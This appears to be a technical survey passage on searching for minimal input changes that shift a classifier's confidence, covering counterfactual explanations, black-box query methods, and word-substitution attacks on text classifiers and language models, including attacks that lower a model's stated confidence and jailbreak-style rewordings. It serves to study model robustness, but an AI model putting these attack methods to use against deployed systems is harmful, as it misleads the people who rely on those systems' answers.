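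The explanation describes the model's behavior, not cause and effect in the world. A service worker who became a manager would probably also work more than the 12 hours a week in this file, which would change the model's confidence again.

Le and colleagues find these answers with a *mixed-integer solver*, a program that handles numbers and categories together and can prove that its answer is optimal. The method relies on knowing the form of the model. Their model is a logistic regression, so its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, and a margin below 45% with the same label means log-odds between 0 and 0.97. A solver can use this condition directly, but only if it has the weights.

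Le and colleagues also offer a graph of how the score changes as one feature takes each of its possible values. Unlike a table of examples, the graph can't show the effect of changing two features together, but it makes a trend or a maximum easier to see.

### What people learned from the tables and graphs

Le and colleagues tested both formats in two studies with 90 online participants each. One study used the income model, and the other used a model that predicts whether employees will leave their company. In each study, 30 participants saw tables of examples, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanation. Everyone answered ten questions asking which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "not enough information" scored zero.

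The next table gives the effect sizes from the earlier version for each explanation format, relative to showing no explanation. An effect of 0 means no difference, and 1 means everyone who saw the explanation scored higher than everyone who didn't.

| Study | Understanding, tables | Understanding, graphs | Trust, tables | Trust, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
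| Employees leaving | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Both formats clearly improved understanding, and neither study found a statistically significant difference between them. The evidence on trust is weaker than it looks. Le and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of 0.21, but with 30 people per group, an effect of that size would normally give a p-value of about 0.16. The test probably counted each participant's eight trust ratings as separate observations. More trust is also not always better, and the studies did not test whether people trusted the model more when it was right, or whether they made better decisions.

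Participants also explained their choices in writing, and Le and colleagues analysed 1,112 of these comments. Some categories, such as job level, appeared as numbers, and people often assumed that a higher number meant a higher score. This mistake accounted for 39 of 41 wrong answers about categories in the employee study's table group, and for 21 of 27 in its graph group. It never occurred in the income study, which used words for all its categories.

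People who saw tables also tended to look for the most similar example instead of a trend. One question offered daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, and the model was most confident at the lowest rate. A participant chose 247 because it was closest to an example with a rate of 400. Graphs reduced this kind of error, but many people wouldn't extend a trend beyond the plotted range. An explanation should therefore use words for categories and cover all the values the reader is likely to ask about.

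### Uncertainty tools without the model's parameters

CLUE needs the classifier's gradient and the solver of Le and colleagues needs its weights, so neither works on a hidden model as published. Only the optimiser has to change. In CLUE, the searcher owns the autoencoder and can run it freely. The only information the searcher needs from the classifier is its uncertainty on each decoded input, which can be computed with access to the classifier's scores. A black-box version would propose latent codes, decode them, query the classifier with the results, and pass the sum of uncertainty and distance to an optimiser that needs no gradient.

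Finite differences can estimate the gradient, and the short latent code keeps the number of queries low. With a code of 20 numbers, each step takes 40 queries, so CLUE's maximum of 35 steps would take 1,400. Estimating the gradient over the pixels of a 28 by 28 image would take 1,568 queries per step. Genetic search also works on latent codes, and it suits tabular data because a mutation can replace one occupation with another. When it searches the table's features directly, it can keep some of them fixed, such as age, and discard any candidate that changes the label.

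The simplest version of GLAM-CLUE needs almost no adapting for black-box use. Its training uses the autoencoder and two groups of inputs, one certain and one uncertain, but not the classifier's gradient. A searcher could query the classifier once with each of the roughly 6,000 training images of the digit 4, sort the images into the two groups by entropy, and learn the shift from the uncertain group to the certain one. Each new explanation would then take one more query to check that it worked. The graphs of Le and colleagues also need only queries, ten for a feature with ten possible values.

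Neither Antorán and colleagues nor Ley and colleagues tested a black-box version, so the number of queries it would need in practice is unknown. Searching in latent space doesn't guarantee plausible results. Gal and Smith's grid search decoded points far from the training data and found garbage images that a network classified confidently. A black-box version should therefore limit the distance from the original input's latent code, as δ-CLUE does.

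### Adapting tools that change labels

Many more black-box tools exist for finding the nearest input with a different label. Le and colleagues point out that such algorithms could search for a change in confidence instead.

Some of these tools use *Bayesian optimisation* to reduce the number of queries. After each query, the method fits a statistical model, which is quick to compute, to all the results. For each untried input, the model predicts a result and a margin of error. The method then chooses the input with the largest expected improvement over the best one found. Suppose one candidate is predicted to beat the current best by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another is predicted to equal the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The method tries the second candidate because its expected improvement is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the first. The second scores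 higher because its wider margin of error means it could be much better than the current best.

*Adapting sampling for Counterfactual Explanations* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) applies this idea to models that return only labels. The method fits a *Gaussian process*, a flexible statistical model, to the labels returned so far and uses it to estimate the probability $\hat f(x)$ of one class. It then minimises the distance from the original input plus $\lambda\,|\hat f(x)-0.5|$, increasing $\lambda$ at each step so that the search ends at a nearby point on the decision boundary. The search also penalises changing many features, keeps fixed the features the person can't change, and rejects candidates that are unusually isolated from the known data.

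The tests used random forests, which have no useful gradient. The table shows averages over 100 random inputs from each of four numerical data sets. Distances are measured in standard deviations of each feature. BayCon is an earlier method that also uses surrogate models, and MOC is a genetic search.

| Data set | Queries, their method | Queries, BayCon | Queries, MOC | Distance, their method | Distance, BayCon | Distance, MOC |
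|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 72 | 1,239 | 1,753 | 2.46 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| Breast cancer | 67 | 2,045 | 890 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 3.36 |
| Software defects | 57 | 3,730 | 1,104 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 11.87 |
| Blood donation | 63 | 1,091 | 504 | 1.83 | 0.82 | 1.80 |

The new method made between 1/65 and 1/17 as many queries as BayCon, but BayCon found shorter changes on all four data sets. On the blood donation data, BayCon's changes were less than half as long. Guerrero and Rojas argue that their method's changes are more plausible, because BayCon's were further from typical data by their measure. A user who wants the smallest possible change would still have reason to make more queries.

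Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 would not make this method search for inputs where the hidden model's confidence is 0.8. The estimated probability reflects the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the label after a few dozen queries, and the hidden model might return 0.99 at the same point. With score access, the searcher could instead fit the Gaussian process to the hidden model's log-odds, search for inputs with the target log-odds, and reject any that change the label. Guerrero and Rojas did not try this.

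Another approach is to train a surrogate that is accurate only in the regions the search visits. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to move inputs into a chosen class and a second to serve as the surrogate. Each round, the method queries the hidden model at the points where the first network's paths currently end and adjusts the surrogate to match its outputs there, so it uses no queries on regions the search never visits.

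The surrogate also estimates plausibility. Tan and colleagues add random noise to its training data, labelled as an extra "noise" class. To separate real inputs from noise, the surrogate must learn where real inputs are common. With uniform noise and ideal training, its raw score for a class minus its raw score for noise equals the logarithm of that class's density at the point, plus a constant. The search avoids points where this difference is low. Tan and colleagues report that the resulting label changes carry over better to different models, and that finding them takes fewer queries than methods that compare whole ensembles.

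To change uncertainty rather than the predicted class, the method would need a surrogate that matches the hidden model's probabilities, and it would search for a target confidence within the original class. The density rule would help a search for higher confidence but could hinder a search for lower confidence, because uncertain inputs often lie between classes, where Tan and colleagues expect real data to be sparse.

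### Whether low uncertainty is a sign of plausibility

Training a separate model of the data takes effort, so some researchers use the classifier's own uncertainty to judge plausibility. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* that a counterfactual with low epistemic uncertainty should look realistic, because epistemic uncertainty should be low near the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes overlap, so a counterfactual with low aleatoric uncertainty should be unambiguous, for instance a clear 4 instead of something between a 4 and a 9.

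Their method repeatedly changes the single feature with the most influence on the target class, until an ensemble's average probability for that class is high enough. It doesn't need a separate term for uncertainty, because predictive entropy is zero when the average probability reaches 1. They scored realism by comparing how well two autoencoders reproduce the counterfactual, one trained on the target class and the other on the original class. A lower score means the counterfactual is more realistic.

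| Data set | Schut and colleagues | Method guided by typical examples | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 2.81 | 1.06 |
| Boston housing | 0.85 | 2.55 | 1.50 |

The new method had the best score on all three data sets, but its changes were two to three times as large in $\ell_1$ as those of the ordinary attack. Schut and colleagues used the ensemble's gradients and left a black-box version for future work.

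Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also argue for using uncertainty, but their results are more mixed. Across nine data sets, searches that required low epistemic uncertainty produced more plausible counterfactuals than those that only lowered total uncertainty. But their complete method scored poorly on plausibility when it used uncertainty alone, and improved markedly when they added distance from the original input. They attribute the poor score partly to the plausibility measure, which depends on distance.

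Some models make confident predictions in regions where they had no training data. In a logistic model whose weight vector has norm 2, any point 5 units from the boundary has a confidence of 0.99995, even if the nearest training example is far away. Most black-box searches also can't isolate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because the service returns only averaged probabilities.

When the search aims to lower uncertainty, this test of plausibility is also circular, because every successful result has low uncertainty by construction, including the noisy digit at the start of this section. If the search aims to raise uncertainty instead, the test would reject every success. The searcher should therefore judge plausibility using something that the search did not optimise, such as a separately trained density model or ensemble, or ask a person who knows what real cases look like.

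## Text classifiers and language models

A search on images can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but a search on text has to make discrete edits by replacing, deleting or misspelling words. Closeness is also harder to define for text. Changing every pixel in a photo of a cat by 8/255 still leaves a photo of the same cat, while deleting the single word "not" from a review reverses its meaning. A close text therefore has to keep the original's meaning and differ from it by only a few edits.

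### Measuring closeness between texts

*RL-ATTACK* (2026) measures changes to a text in two common ways. It calculates the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that changed, and it compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent meaning, by the cosine of the angle between them.

Searches usually reject any text whose similarity to the original is below a threshold, but the published thresholds are hard to compare. *Confidence Elicitation* requires a similarity of 0.84, and *Lost In Translation* (2023) lists 0.5 for the same kind of attack. These could be the same rule. Two embeddings 0.5 radians (29 degrees) apart have a similarity of 0.5 if similarity is 1 minus the angle, and 0.84 if the angle is first divided by π. But if *Lost In Translation* did divide by π, its threshold would allow angles of up to 90 degrees, and almost any sentence would pass.

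A high similarity score doesn't guarantee natural text. In *Confidence Elicitation*, successful edits to film reviews had an average similarity of 0.88 to the originals, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 70 to 111.

### Searching word by word

Most word-level searches follow TextFooler, the greedy method of *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler tries to change the label. An underconfidence version works like this:

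1. Submit the text and note the predicted label $y$ and its confidence.
2. Delete each word in turn, submit the result and record how far the confidence falls.
3. Sort the words from the largest fall to the smallest.
4. For the first word on the list, collect replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and drop any that make the whole sentence too dissimilar.
5. Submit the rest. Among those that keep the label, choose the one that lowers confidence most.
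6. Go on to the next word until confidence reaches the target.

The score in step 2, as *BufferSearch* (2023) writes it for deletions that keep the label, is

$$I(w_i) = p_y(X) - p_y(X \setminus w_i)$$

where $X$ is the text and $X \setminus w_i$ is the text without word $i$. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) chooses replacements by the same kind of difference, using the probability of the true class. To raise confidence, the searcher reverses the signs.

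In an example with invented scores, a classifier labels the sentence "The film is a warm and clever comedy" as positive, and the searcher wants to lower its confidence to 0.70 or less. The search skips words such as "the" and "and".

| Query | Change to the sentence | Confidence in "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.94 | starting point |
| 2 | delete "film" | 0.94 | fall of 0.00 |
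| 3 | delete "warm" | 0.90 | fall of 0.04 |
| 4 | delete "clever" | 0.86 | fall of 0.08 |
| 5 | delete "comedy" | 0.93 | fall of 0.01 |
| 6 | "clever" becomes "smart" | 0.93 | discard |
| 7 | "clever" becomes "cunning" | 0.82 | keep |
| 8 | also, "warm" becomes "gentle" | 0.66 | keep, target reached |
| 9 | also, "warm" becomes "mild" | 0.38 | discard, label is now negative |

The search ends with two replacements, but one might have been enough. Suppose that changing only "warm" to "mild" gives 0.68. The greedy search never tries this, because it has already replaced "clever" by the time it reaches "warm". The effect of deleting a word is also a poor guide to the effect of its most damaging replacement. "Warm" ranked second, even though replacing it with "mild" has a larger effect than any replacement for "clever".

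Ranking words by deleting them one at a time can fail completely when two words are redundant cues for the label. In an illustration from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), deleting one of two such words lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Log-odds would rank the words in the same order, so finding redundant words requires deleting several at once. Delaunay tested up to 512 combinations of deletions per text. Using log-odds helped identify redundant trigger words that he had planted, but gave no consistent benefit on natural text.

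### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A classifier built for one task returns class probabilities, but a general language model produces text, so anyone using the model as a classifier has to get a confidence score another way.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next token. The searcher assigns a letter to each class, asks the model to answer with one letter, and reads the probability of each letter. Many commercial services hide these numbers. *Stated confidence* is a figure or phrase that the searcher asks the model to give, such as "80%" or "high". *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. This measure works with any service whose answers vary between calls.

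Delaunay timed one model with four billion parameters on a single graphics card, and his results give an idea of the relative computing times. The table's times for ten answers are his times for one answer multiplied by ten.

| Signal | Time per reading | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.12 s | fine, and often identical on repeated calls |
| Stated probabilities | 1.1 s | often a few round values |
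| Agreement among ten one-token answers | 1.2 s | steps of 0.1, standard error 0.13 at a true share of 0.8 |
| Agreement among ten answers with written reasoning | 185 s | the same |

A greedy search on a 20-word sentence, with 40 candidate replacements for each of five words, requires up to 221 uncertainty readings. All 221 take less than half a minute with token probabilities, but more than 11 hours with reasoned answers.

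The signals also measure different things. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final token reflects only the reasoning it wrote in that run. Another run might reach a different answer with equal certainty, and only repeated answers would show this.

A reported "confidence" needs checking because its formula can change between software versions. Delaunay studied *typed decision models*, a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Ollama, the software that ran them, computed confidence from those probabilities. For the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, one version gave a confidence of 0.632 and a later one gave 0.844. The later formula rescales the top probability so that a tie among all the classes scores 0. With three classes, a confidence of 0.80 under this formula therefore means a top probability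 of 0.87. Adding a second, related question to the request also changed 15.2% of one model's answers to the first, so a searcher should keep everything except the edited text fixed.

### Small edits against returned probabilities

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. They used Jev's probabilities to search for text changes that would make its correct answers wrong. Language models reviewed every altered text and removed any whose right answer might have changed.

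| Edit | Query limit | Altered texts that passed review | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling words | 1,024 | 73% | 24.1% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 256 | 69% | 9.1% |
| Paraphrasing one passage | 64 | 93% | 8.0% |

Submitting the same text again gave a wrong answer in only 0.17% of calls, so these effects are real, but they are small for the number of queries needed. Successful synonym searches took a median of 109 queries, and successful misspelling searches took 578. The review also found that 31% of the synonym edits failed to preserve the answer even though the search had instructions to preserve it, which is a reason for caution about automatic constraints.

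Hu and colleagues also measured how many answers stayed above a confidence threshold of 0.8. Of the answers that had been confident and correct, 99.4% stayed above the threshold without an attack, while 41.3% fell below it under attack. The second figure pools all twelve of their methods, including much stronger ones that insert arguments or instructions, so it is weak evidence of how synonyms and misspellings affect confidence alone.

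### Guiding word substitution with stated confidence

*Confidence Elicitation* uses a model's stated confidence to steer a search when the model returns only text. It prompts the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for two of the data sets and 6 for the third. A second prompt requests a confidence rating for each guess, on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". To estimate a probability for each class, the method converts the ratings to points from 1 to 5, adds up the points for that class plus a small constant, and divides by the total across classes.

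The search chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each and keeps a replacement if it lowers this probability. In one example, a review praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" lowers the estimated confidence in "positive" from 0.87 to 0.67. Replacing "look" with "heed" then flips the label but makes the phrase ungrammatical. An underconfidence search would stop after the first replacement, though "blithely serious" is no longer clearly praise.

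The table compares the share of correct answers that the method changed with the best result of two searches that saw only labels.

| Model | Data | Accuracy before | Stated confidence | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews | 90.6% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | News topics | 61.6% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes-or-no questions | 60.2% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 87.9% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
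| Mistral-7B | News topics | 66.0% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes-or-no questions | 59.9% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

Stated confidence helped in every row, so even this crude signal contains some information about which edits bring the label closer to changing. Success rates were highest on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy and many answers may already have been close to a tie.

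With Llama-3-8B on film reviews, successful searches took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for SSPAttack, the stronger of the two label-only methods in that test. When failed searches are included, SSPAttack used fewer queries, 11 compared with 22. It first looks for a heavily altered text with a different label and then restores the original wording, so it can probably stop early when it finds no such text.

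### How far stated confidence falls

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence a model states, whereas the searches above aim to change the label. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They asked for confidence in four ways: with a direct answer, after written reasoning, after the model rated each step of its reasoning, and as an average over several reasoned answers.

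Two of their attacks adapt the greedy procedure, ranking words by how much deleting each one lowers the stated confidence. One then substitutes synonyms, and the other also misspells words. Of two simpler attacks, one misspells words at random and the other randomly replaces, swaps and deletes them. All the attacks must keep the text similar to the original, but the answer may change. The table gives averages for the four larger and smaller models, with confidence in percentage points.

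| Model | Attack | Average fall | Questions where confidence fell | Fall on those questions | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Ranked, synonyms | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Random word edits | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | Ranked, with misspellings | 4.2 | 27% | 13.7 | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word edits | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 | 27% |
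| GPT-4o | Ranked, with misspellings | 6.6 | 47% | 11.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Random word edits | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 | 13% |

The average falls in confidence are modest, but a fall from 90% to 72% on a single question could well affect whether a person trusts the answer. Random edits did better than ranked synonyms on the two smaller models. Ranking may add little because deleting one word often leaves a round figure such as 90% unchanged, which leaves many words tied.

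The method of asking for confidence affected the results more than the choice of attack. Asking the model to rate each step produced lower initial confidence in most cases, and larger drops. On the yes-or-no questions, ranked edits with misspellings lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence from 83.6% to 61.4% with this method, but only from 92.4% to 84.2% when the model reasoned without rating its steps. Averaging several answers also increased the share of questions where confidence fell, though part of this increase may come from picking the lowest of many noisy averages.

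Obadinma and Zhu also deleted words in order of importance until little of the question remained. The average stated confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value, but the answers changed more often as more words were deleted. A model can therefore state high confidence in its answer to a question that has lost most of its content.

For images and softmax scores, any gradual path to a new label first passes through inputs with small margins. Changes in wording allow no gradual path, and a model's stated confidence need not fall before its answer changes. A model can output "A, 90%" for one wording and "B, 90%" for the next. In an underconfidence search, most edits that lower confidence may therefore change the answer as well.

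None of these attacks tried to raise confidence. Obadinma and Zhu expect less room for that because the models rarely state low confidence.

Obadinma and Zhu tested mitigations against a different attack, a reusable phrase added to the model's general instructions. Two of them, rewriting the prompt before it reaches the model and SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the answers, did not reliably restore the original confidence scores. Both also changed confidence when there was no attack. SmoothLLM changed it on at least 71% of clean questions in every test on Llama-3-8B, and rewriting raised average confidence by 25 points in one of them. Filters that look for unnatural or suspicious text missed most of the attacks. Single-word edits would probably be even harder to catch, but Obadinma and Zhu did not test this.

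### Rewording a question to widen the spread of answers

A model's owner may want to reword questions for the opposite reason, to get a more accurate estimate of uncertainty. Getting the same answer to ten versions of a question seems better evidence than getting it ten times from one version. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on four models that reason at length before answering, with ten answers per question. They compared each method with asking the same question ten times, using three measures of calibration on three data sets, for 36 comparisons across the four models.

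Paraphrasing was significantly better in three comparisons and significantly worse in three. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 3.1% on average. Asking the model to state its confidence was never significantly better and raised ECE by 8.6%.

Three other kinds of rewording, adapted from techniques for getting around a model's safety training, present the same harmless question in an unusual form. The two most effective lowered ECE by 15.8% and 13.8%, with significant improvements in 12 and 18 of the 36 comparisons. They raised the entropy of the answers by 65% and 48%, and neither significantly reduced accuracy. The third raised entropy by only 12% and lowered ECE by 2.9%.

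Biéchy and colleagues explain this by the way reinforcement learning sharpens a model's answers. In their account, training multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning $t$ by a factor that grows with its reward $R$:

$$\pi_\beta(t \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)\, e^{R(x,t)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to it. Suppose the original model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40, and the reasoning behind A earns one more unit of reward than the reasoning behind B. Training raises A to 0.92 with $\beta = 0.5$, but only to 0.80 with $\beta = 1$. A is the top answer in both cases, so accuracy is the same. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.22 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.10 with $\beta = 1$. The paper proves that a moderate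 increase in $\beta$ lowers ECE for a model that is overconfident in this way, given enough repeated answers.

The proof doesn't show that rewording a question has the effect of a larger $\beta$. Biéchy and colleagues checked two of its predictions, more varied answers and more varied reasoning, and found both. But anything that spreads out the answers of an overconfident model can reduce its ECE, so they also used school mathematics problems, on which the models were about 95% accurate and well calibrated. Random noise made calibration worse on these problems, while the rewordings did not worsen it significantly. This suggests that the rewordings spread out answers mainly where the models had reason to be unsure.

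The result means that agreement depends on a question's presentation as well as its content, so a search scored on agreement might reach its target by changing only the presentation. If the model is overconfident, such an "attack" could even improve its calibration, as overconfidence attacks did for image models whose confidence was too low.

### Whether an edit to a text can be minimal

The number of replaced words is a proper distance between texts of equal length, like the $\ell_0$ distance for images. Edit distance extends it to insertions and deletions. Neither measures how much an edit changes the meaning, so replacing "film" with "movie" and replacing "warm" with "cold" each count as one edit. Similarity scores are meant to capture meaning, but they depend on the embedding model, and a different model could rank the same two edits in the opposite order. A budget of "two words and 0.84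 similarity" is therefore a convention and does not guarantee that a reader would see the same meaning.

A searcher can prove that an edit is the smallest possible within a fixed list of allowed replacements. With 20 words and 40 candidates for each, there are 800 single replacements. If none of them reaches the target, a pair that does reach it changes the fewest words possible. At 0.12 seconds per query, checking all 800 takes about a minute and a half. Ruling out every pair as well would take another 304,000 queries, or about ten hours. Comparable proof is rarely possible for high-resolution images. Noisy or stated scores weaken the proof, because a single reading can miss a replacement that works.

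Even the smallest available edit may overshoot the target. In the invented example, no replacement gives exactly 0.70. The attacks on networks of papers had the same limit, because they could not change less than one link. Misspellings allow finer control because there are so many of them, but readers notice them more easily than a well-chosen synonym.

An attacker needs an edit that preserves the text's meaning, but an edit meant to explain a classifier's uncertainty usually has to change the meaning in one respect. For example, if a classifier is uncertain whether a support request is urgent, replacing "soon" with "today" might remove the uncertainty, and the sender could see from the difference in meaning what the request was missing. If swapping in a synonym had the same effect, it would reveal a quirk of the model that is useful to its developer but that the sender can't act on.

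## Checking that a found change is real and nearly minimal

A search stops when the score it reads reaches the target, but that reading can mislead. The file that the real system receives may differ from the numbers the search worked on, or a noisy score may have been lucky. Even a real change may be much larger than necessary. These checks deal with each problem in turn:

1. Save the changed input in the format the system accepts, and query the saved version.
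2. If identical queries return different scores, score the input again with fresh readings.
3. Compare the change with random changes of the same size.
4. Shrink the change towards the original input, then undo its parts one at a time.
5. Search again from other starting points, preferably with another method, and keep the smallest change.
6. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the final input.

If the label has to stay the same, every step must also include a check that it hasn't changed. A change meant as an explanation also needs a separate plausibility test, like the one for CLUE.

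### Querying the saved file

Saving an image in 8 bits rounds every value to a whole brightness level, so any change smaller than half a level disappears. For example, a perturbation of 0.0019 at every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.74. This could change the confidence considerably, but the saved file would be identical to the original.

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding makes almost no difference to attacks with large perturbations. When an attack stops just past the decision boundary, however, rounding sometimes moves the image back across and undoes the attack. An underconfidence search stops just short of the boundary, so rounding may instead flip the label.

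When rounding pixel values weakens a found change, a searcher can often repair it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) rounds the image and, if the attack has weakened, adjusts one pixel value at a time until it works again. This repair never failed in the paper's tests, which counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide how to round each value, so a searcher with only black-box access would need a surrogate model. Either method can make the perturbation larger, so the distance should be measured on the saved file.

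Resizing can cause the same problem. Obadinma and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-100 images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels for their models. A perturbation added after enlarging can contain detail that a 32 by 32 file cannot store. If the real system enlarges the images itself, the search has to perturb the small file.

### When the best score is partly luck

A service that averages 30 dropout passes, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, returns scores with a standard error of 0.018. A search that scores many equally good candidates and keeps the one with the best score will choose one with a large, favourable error. The table shows how much better the chosen candidate's score is than its true value on average, assuming normally distributed errors.

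| Candidates scored | Winner's average error, in standard errors | In confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.070 |

With 1,000 candidates, the search could appear to raise confidence from 0.60 to 0.66 when the true confidence hasn't changed. Larger steps reduce the noise in an estimated slope, but they don't prevent this error. If the candidates' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.018, the best of 1,000 appears 0.084 better than average, but only half of that difference is real.

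The remedy is to score the winner again with fresh passes, whose errors did not influence the choice. With 300 fresh passes, the standard error is 0.006. If the best 20 candidates are re-scored this way and the highest is picked, that is a new selection and the winner's score can be about 0.01 too high, so the final choice needs another fresh set of passes.

Lucky scores can also make the search reject better candidates. If the stored best score is 0.059 too high, a new candidate that is truly 0.03 better will beat it only about 5% of the time. Scoring the current best input again at each comparison prevents this but doubles the number of queries.

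A model with random outputs can also give the same image different labels on different runs, so one label check is not enough. The attack of Galil and El-Yaniv rejects any image whose label has changed, but the accuracy of VGG16 with 30 dropout passes still varied between 73.22% and 73.35% across their tests. This is probably because an image near the decision boundary can keep its label in one set of passes and lose it in the next.

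### Comparing with random changes of the same size

If a model is so sensitive that almost any noise changes its confidence, a found perturbation reveals little about what the model relies on. To test for this, one can keep the size of every pixel change and choose its sign at random. The randomized perturbation has the same length as the original by all four common distances, apart from small differences where a pixel reaches the limit of its range.

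In the logistic model with weights of norm 2, a perturbation of length 0.41 can lower confidence from 0.90 to 0.80. If the model has 3,072 equally weighted inputs, a random perturbation of that length typically changes confidence by about 0.001. If the found change were no more effective than random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of changing confidence more than all 19 random perturbations it was compared with, so 19 comparisons are a reasonable minimum. For a loan application, each comparison would change the same number of features as the found change, by random plausible amounts.

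Passing this test is only weak evidence that a change is nearly minimal, because random noise is poor at finding smaller changes. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) estimated distances to the decision boundary using a pool of seven attacks, one of which was uniform noise. Removing the noise and a one-step gradient attack barely changed how well the pool's estimates predicted the true distances.

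### Shrinking the change

Bisection looks for a shorter change on the straight line between the original and the changed input. Suppose a search has lowered confidence from 0.90 to 0.73 with a perturbation of length 0.60, but the target was only 0.80. In the logistic model, the next queries go like this:

| Length tried | Confidence | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.83 | no |
| 0.450 | 0.79 | yes |
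| 0.375 | 0.81 | no |
| 0.413 | 0.798 | yes |

Four queries have cut the length of the change by almost a third. For images, each midpoint should be rounded to whole brightness levels before the query. Bisection finds a point that only just meets the target, but a shorter change may also meet it, even on the same line, because a deep network's confidence can rise and fall along that line.

Bisection corrects the length of a perturbation but not its direction. Suppose all 3,072 inputs have equal weight and a random search has moved each by the same amount, 75% of them in the helpful direction and the rest in the harmful direction. The resulting perturbation is 60 degrees away from the best one. After bisection its length is 0.81, twice the minimum of 0.41. Returning the inputs that moved in the harmful direction to their original values and bisecting again reduces the length to 0.47.

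Undoing changes one at a time is most practical when there are few of them. *PAR* (2026), a method for suggesting changes to people a model has rejected, starts with the feature that changed least. It restores the original value and keeps the restoration if the input still gets the desired decision and obeys constraints such as the budget. It repeats this for all the changed features until a full pass restores none, because restoring one feature can make the change to another unnecessary.

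The order can affect which features remain. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) instead searches through subsets of the changed features and returns the smallest change that works. Ten changed features have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 20 have more than a million.

Even the best subset may not be the smallest change overall. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*, call a change *minimal* if no smaller part of it would reach the target, and *optimal* if no other change would reach the target with fewer features. Suppose an applicant can reach the target with a higher income and a longer record of employment, but not with either alone. That change is minimal, but it isn't optimal if repaying one small debt would also be enough. Undoing parts of the change would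 never reveal the debt repayment.

### Starting again elsewhere

New starting points help only if they lead to different parts of the input space. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the distances found by a gradient attack with the true minimum distances on a small network in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. Where the attack did badly, its first steps had often led away from the nearest solution, and taking a few random steps first didn't help much. An attack that did badly for one target label also tended to do badly for others. Several runs that agree on a distance are therefore weak evidence that it is the minimum.

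A label-only search can use more varied starting points. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) runs HopSkipJump from an image of every other class and keeps the shortest distance found. To save queries, it drops classes whose distance shrinks slowly in the early rounds.

Changing the method can matter more than changing the starting point. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that alter a few pixels to flip the label. On two networks trained to resist a particular gradient attack, that attack failed on 75% to 84% of images, while random search failed on 35% to 61%. On one ImageNet transformer, random search failed more often, on 40.3% of images compared with 30.5% for the gradient attack.

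The paper's own attack uses the gradient to propose changes and the true loss to decide whether to accept them. It was significantly stronger than the standard combination of three attacks in 8 of 18 tests, so the standard combination's results overstated the robustness of the networks in those 8 tests.

### Upper and lower bounds

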